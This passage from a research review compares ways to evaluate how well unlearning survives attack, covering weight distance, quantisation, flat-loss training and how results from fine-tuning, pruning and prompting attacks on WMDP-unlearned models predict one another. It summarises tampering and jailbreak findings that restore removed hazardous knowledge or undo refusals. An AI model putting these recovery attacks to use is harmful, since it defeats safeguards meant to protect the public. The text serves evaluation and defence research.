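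A large weight distance does not by itself show that a model has forgotten anything. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, moving the model by a distance of about 404, compared with 443 for FRP. Fine-tuning on retain data then lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for FRP. The noisy model therefore looks about as robust as the FRP model by distance and recovery gap, even though it had forgotten almost nothing. Its accuracy before the attack was 56.2%, compared with 58.3% for the original model. Its FRAG score was far lower than FRP's (0.39 against 9.20), and its accuracy after the attack was higher, at about 54% against 42%.

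### Linear mode connectivity

Distance also ignores what lies between the two models. Linear mode connectivity concerns the straight line from the original weights θ₀ to the unlearned weights θᵤ. With L for the prediction error on retained data and t running from 0 to 1, the barrier is the largest value of:

L((1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ) − [(1 − t)L(θ₀) + tL(θᵤ)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly connected, so the weights can move in a straight line from one to the other without losing general ability along the way. Relearning should then be easier, because fine-tuning doesn't have to pass through a damaged model. A high barrier would rule out only the straight path, and fine-tuning might still follow another.

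A flat path makes it possible for fine-tuning to return the model to its original weights, but doesn't cause it to. If the model fits the retained data equally well at every point on the line between the unlearned and original weights, fine-tuning on those data produces no gradient along the line towards the original. Recovery also depends on how the forgotten answers change along the path. Wang and colleagues moved along this line by blending unlearned models with their original. Blending could restore general ability in both their gradient ascent and NPO models, but the forgotten answers returned at different points along the line.

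Chen and colleagues tested distance but not connectivity, so their results leave open whether a barrier would forecast recovery in language models.

### Quantisation

Weight distance also matters for quantization, a test that needs no training. Storing weights in four bits leaves only 16 possible values for each, so rounding may remove a small unlearning edit. According to Xu and colleagues, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that low-bit compression brought back forgotten behaviour without access to the forget set.

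The distances in the previous table imply small changes to each weight. NPO moved the smaller model by 0.75, which over roughly a billion weights is a typical change of 0.75/√10⁹, or about 0.000024. The weights that FRP removed had a typical size of about 0.02. Sixteen evenly spaced values from −0.06 to 0.06 would be 0.008 apart, more than 300 times the typical NPO change. Real formats space the values unevenly, but the comparison would be similar.

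Fewer than one weight in 300 would therefore round to a different value than before unlearning. But each of those weights moves by a full step, and if the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, the average movement across all weights equals the original edit. Rounding concentrates the edit in a few weights and adds noise, but it doesn't necessarily cancel the edit entirely. This could be one reason quantisation restores knowledge in some tests and not in others.

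These edits are probably small mostly because developers use a low learning rate, which helps preserve utility, and train only briefly. The retain loss, which serves the same purpose, is also a common explanation but seems to matter less. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient ascent, which has no retain loss, moved the two models by 0.88 and 1.36, only about 50% farther than GradDiff and still tiny compared with the rounding step.

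Later results are mixed. Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation sharply raised NPO's score on forgotten books but recovered nothing on WMDP. Lee, Kim and Jo found that Extraction Strength had an average stability of 0.970 under quantisation on TOFU, which would be a relative change of about 6% if every model had changed equally. Many of the scores fell. Xu and colleagues found that quantisation couldn't restore models that had collapsed after repeated deletion requests, although relearning often could.

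A rise after rounding is strong evidence of suppression, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence against it, because fine-tuning restores WMDP knowledge to RMU models even though rounding did not.

### Flat loss surfaces

If a small change to the weights undoes unlearning, one remedy is to train for forgetting that survives small changes. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). In outline, the training minimises:

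[largest forget loss for any weight change of size ρ or less] + λ × retain loss

This favours regions where the forget loss is flat. Near a minimum with curvature h, moving the weights by d raises the loss by about ½hd². Cutting the curvature to a quarter therefore doubles how far an attacker must move the weights to get the same rise in loss. An attacker who takes more steps can still cover that distance, so flatness alone should delay recovery but not prevent it.

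In Fan and colleagues' later comparison of twelve methods, adding SAM to NPO helped against both kinds of fine-tuning. The 2026 results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* are inconsistent. Adding SAM to MLP breaking with CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 8.7 points on cybersecurity but raised it by 1.7 on biology. Adding it to RMU with CIR lowered accuracy on cybersecurity by 1.3 points. The last two differences each amount to less than one question on the held-out sets, so in this paper SAM seems to have made a visible difference only for MLP breaking with CIR on cybersecurity.

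These experiments tested a training method and didn't compare the flatness of finished models with how much knowledge they recovered. Such a comparison would have to account for collapsed models, which can be flat because small changes to their weights no longer affect what they write. Xu and colleagues found that aggressive repeated unlearning permanently shifted the Fisher values downwards, which they interpret as a flatter loss surface. Researchers would also need to measure flatness on the retain set to distinguish collapse from robust unlearning.

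### What each measurement requires and forecasts

| Measurement | What it requires | Language-model evidence | Relation to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Original model, forget-set answers and, for a full scale, a never-exposed model | 150 unlearned 1B models on TOFU | Stable under relearning, but no reported correlation with accuracy after attack |
| Mean PCA distance | Original model and sample text | Mainly Yi-6B after repeated gradient ascent | Separated repairable from unrepairable models |
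| CKA and Fisher information | A reference model and sample text | Yi-6B and TOFU models | Mostly descriptive |
| Weight distance | Original weights | 30 checkpoints on TOFU | Weak forecast (−0.36) |
| FRAG | Original model, forget and retain text | The same 30 checkpoints, and a few models on WMDP | Better forecast (−0.78), but coarse among trained methods |
| Quantisation | Only the unlearned model and test questions | TOFU, MUSE and WMDP | A rise reveals suppression, no rise is inconclusive |
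| Flatness | Gradients on forget and retain text | Training with SAM on WMDP | Untested as a forecast |

Internal measurements can run quickly enough that time is not the main obstacle to using them. On a one-billion-parameter model, FRAG takes 25 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest relearning attack Chen and colleagues report. The Unlearning Depth Score takes 19 seconds on a model of that size and about three minutes on an eight-billion-parameter model, excluding the time needed to create the baseline.

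Access to the models is a greater problem. A developer always has the original model, so it can make every measurement except the full depth score before release. An outside auditor may receive only the unlearned weights, and quantisation is then the only test in the table they can run without asking the developer for more. Even an auditor with both models has no established threshold. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest a cut-off of 0.77 for the depth score, but they chose it to separate models that had learned TOFU's facts from models that had not, and they did not attack either group.

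## Whether success of one attack predicts success of another

An evaluator can run an attack that takes little compute and use the result to forecast untried attacks, instead of relying on clean scores or internal measurements of the unattacked model. Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, where buildings must withstand loads several times greater than expected. Prompting attacks can't provide such a safety margin, because the best prompt an evaluator finds gives only a lower limit on what prompting can extract. Fine-tuning might provide one, and it takes little compute. In Che and colleagues' experiments, one gradient-guided prompt search needed at least 5,120 forward passes, while most fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer.

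### The matrix of models and attacks

To see how attacks relate to one another, Che and colleagues arranged the results of their benchmark in a matrix, with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the eleven attacks. Each entry is a recovery gap on WMDP's biology questions. They subtracted the column average from each entry and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score:

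entry = √Sᵢ × (Gᵢⱼ − Ḡⱼ)

Here Gᵢⱼ is the gap for model i under attack j, Ḡⱼ is the average gap for that attack, and Sᵢ is the model's unlearning score. They then ran a principal component analysis. Each component is a pattern of attack results that tend to vary together, and three components explained 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues conclude that robustness is low-dimensional, so a few numbers about a model would nearly determine its results under all eleven attacks. The first component mainly separates the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other nine attacks.

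The 89% may overstate how closely the attacks are related. Che and colleagues don't mention scaling the columns to the same spread, and fine-tuning changed accuracy far more than prompting did. Suppose the gaps had a standard deviation of 15 points under two fine-tuning attacks and 4 points under the other nine, and all eleven were unrelated. Three components would still explain (225 + 225 + 16) / (450 + 144), or 78%, of the variation. With equal spreads, they would explain only 27%. Repeating the analysis on standardised columns would show how much of the result comes from real links between attacks.

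The correlations between pairs of attacks don't have this problem. Correlations between prompting attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with one another and with prompting attacks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia and pruning behaved much like the prompting attacks that don't use gradients. The attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers differed considerably, even from one another.

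### Correlated predictors and upper estimates

Let x be a model's recovery gap under a test attack and y its gap under an untried attack. The test attack is a good predictor if y is close to a + bx, with the same constants a and b for all models. It gives a conservative upper estimate if y ≤ x for nearly every model. An attack can meet either condition without meeting the other. Fine-tuning that returned every model to 70% accuracy might recover more knowledge than any prompting attack without showing which models were most vulnerable to prompts. An attack that always recovered half as much as the untried one would predict it perfectly but always underestimate it.

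In Che and colleagues' experiments, different tampering attacks served these two purposes.

| Test attack | Use for forecasting prompting attacks |
|---|---|
| Perturbing the input vectors or a hidden layer | Correlated predictor |
| Pruning, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia | Correlated predictor, including for an attack from the UK AI Security Institute |
| The stronger of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers | Upper estimate |

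The stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or exceeded the best of the five prompting attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute's attack was a harder test because only the co-authors from the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded that attack on 60 models. The correlations were also weaker for the institute's attack, but they held for pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning.

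The upper estimate can be very loose. For the eight selected models in the benchmark table, accuracy after the best tampering attack was 7 to 40 points higher than after the best prompting attack. The correlation between the two accuracies is only 0.26, and about zero without TAR. RepNoise, for example, reached 65% under tampering but only 30% under prompting. A company that only lets outsiders send prompts would learn little from the 65% about how its model compares with others. The figure matters directly to a company that publishes the weights, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model.

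Predictions worked less well when the questions changed. Che and colleagues took results from the institute's separate biology evaluation, removed the part that ordinary WMDP accuracy explained, and tried to predict the rest from tampering attacks on WMDP. The correlations were weak, except for pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning.

### What tampering adds to a forecast

Che and colleagues also fitted linear regressions to predict a model's gap under the most successful of six prompting attacks, including the institute's. To imitate an evaluator who receives a model trained with an unfamiliar method, they held out all models from one unlearning method, fitted the regression on the rest and tested it on the held-out models, repeating this for each method. They also excluded one prompting attack at a time from the predictors.

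With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case success was 0.77 using only prompting attacks and 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering attacks. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions accounted for about 59% and 69% of the variation in worst-case success.

However, the comparison favours tampering, because Che and colleagues report the best combination of predictors in each case. With one prompting attack excluded, there are only five ways to choose four of the other five. Adding the six tampering attacks raises this to 330, including the original five, so the best result can't get worse and may improve by luck. If they chose predictors the same way when predicting the average success of prompting attacks, the larger choice may not produce much improvement by itself, because tampering did not consistently help there.

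The test also favours prompting because the worst-case result is the maximum over all six prompting attacks, including those that serve as predictors. Two of the most effective, both gradient-guided, also had a correlation of 0.88. Che and colleagues argue that tampering would add more information about a new attack that was less similar to the existing ones. That seems reasonable, but it can't be tested with these data.

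The forecasts were also fairly coarse. Forecasts from the best combination of three attacks were typically off by about 4.5 percentage points, if the published 0.0453 is a fraction of 1. In the benchmark table, the best prompting attack raised accuracy by only 1 to 14 points, so a 4.5-point error would often hide the differences between methods.

### How much evidence 65 models provide

The 65 checkpoints are not independent, so 64 successes out of 65 are weaker evidence than they seem. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which fine-tuning fails to give an upper estimate would be about 7%. If each of the eight methods counted as only one independent trial, the limit would be 31% even with eight successes out of eight.

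The researchers weighted each model by its unlearning score in both the component analysis and the correlations with prompting attacks. In the component analysis, the selected representation rerouting model counts more than ten times as much as the selected TAR model. This weighting keeps badly damaged models from dominating, but it also reduces the influence of TAR, the method that best resisted fine-tuning. The low-dimensional pattern therefore mostly describes models that already had good clean scores.

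Using recovery gaps can also create a correlation between two attacks. Each gap subtracts the same clean accuracy, F, from an accuracy after attack, so:

Cov(A₁ − F, A₂ − F) = Cov(A₁, A₂) − Cov(A₁, F) − Cov(A₂, F) + Var(F)

Early checkpoints still answer many biology questions and have little to regain under any attack, while later ones have more. The results of two attacks could therefore correlate partly because both reflect how far unlearning had progressed. The weighting reduces this problem, since early checkpoints should have low unlearning scores. A better test would compare accuracies after attack among checkpoints with similar clean accuracy.

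Relying on one base model is another limitation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same kind of safety training and tested them on the same prompts. The success rates of individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

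Chang and colleagues studied which prompts overcome refusals, not whether the success of a prompting attack predicts the success of a fine-tuning attack. But their result suggests that models from one pretraining run can share weaknesses that models from a second run would not have.

### Prompting attacks and relearning

Fan and colleagues attacked their twelve unlearned models with an improved gradient-guided prompt search. Robustness to these prompts correlated more closely with robustness to relearning on the forget set than with robustness to unrelated fine-tuning. They suggest this is because both prompting and relearning are worst-case attacks that use material related to the forgotten subject.

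Che and colleagues, by contrast, found that the success of fine-tuning on Wikipedia was one of the better predictors of the success of prompting attacks, while fine-tuning on biology papers was mainly useful as an upper estimate. The difference in unrelated data may explain part of the disagreement. Che and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which was also their retain set during unlearning, whereas Fan and colleagues used data from mathematics and language-classification tasks.

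General damage to the models could also make resistance to one attack predict resistance to another, even if the attacks don't exploit the same weakness. Among methods without special protection, the prediction-based ones that had resisted relearning also generally resisted prompts. Fan and colleagues suspect this was because unlearning had damaged the models' ability to write.

Twelve models are also too few to compare two correlations precisely. If the true relationship were linear and the sample correlation were 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9.

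Fan and colleagues repeated part of their study on Qwen2.5-14B, testing only NPO and RMU and leaving out the prompting attack. Relearning brought the NPO model to 69% on WMDP and the RMU model to 79%. After unrelated fine-tuning, the NPO model reached 53 to 70%, depending on the task, and the RMU model only 32 to 36%. The ranking of the two methods under one attack was therefore the reverse of their ranking under the other.

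### Tests on other models and with stronger attacks

Nobody appears to have repeated Che and colleagues' full comparison on another base model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) provides a partial check on whether the success of one prompting attack predicts the success of another. It tests five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B but does not include fine-tuning attacks. The table gives Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with the retain set. In the last column, the prompt began with solved questions from ordinary school and college biology.

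| Method | Clean (%) | Gradient-guided search (%) | Dialogue injection (%) | Multi-turn attack (%) | Solved examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 28.6 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 28.8 |

The correlation between the gradient-guided search and the multi-turn attack is 0.28, far below the correlations among Che and colleagues' prompting attacks, although the 0.28 figure compares accuracies instead of gaps and covers five models. Testing with the solved examples takes little compute and would have revealed ELM's weakness, but it would have missed NPO's, since the search raised NPO's accuracy to 52%.

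SimNPO's accuracy fell under every attack. An evaluator looking for an upper estimate should therefore include the clean accuracy when taking the maximum.

The attacks' results differed even more on Llama. The gradient-guided search brought the five methods to between 28% and 62%, while dialogue injection and the multi-turn attack left all of them between 24.7% and 25.9%. Of the three attacks, only the search had access to the model's gradients.

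Refusal training provides more evidence about whether weak attacks predict strong ones, although refusing a request differs from forgetting the answer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. For each pair, it kept the most harmful result that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could select a model that complied with requests but had lost much of its ability. For example, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

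One of the protected models used CRL, a defence that changes how the model represents harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, it averaged 0.26 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model. This advantage disappeared after malicious tampering, when both models averaged 0.85.

A weakened version of an attack can also be a poor predictor of how the full version will perform. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a fine-tuning attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, every defended model in the experiment still reached at least 0.82. If developers tune a defence against a weak attack, that attack may no longer predict how the defence will perform against a stronger one.

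Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, found a case where clean behaviour predicted robustness rankings very well. They ran six prompting attacks on 33 models and compared the results with three faster tests. Sending the harmful request unchanged best predicted the ranking across model families, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. It took about one second per request, while the six attacks together took about 29 minutes. But it poorly predicted how often the attacks succeeded, because fewer than 5% of direct requests generally succeeded on all but the least robust models.

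This may not work as well for WMDP. A model that refuses nearly everything has a direct success rate close to zero, so the difference between 1% and 3% can be informative if the evaluator sends enough requests. A two-point difference near the guessing level on WMDP could easily be noise.
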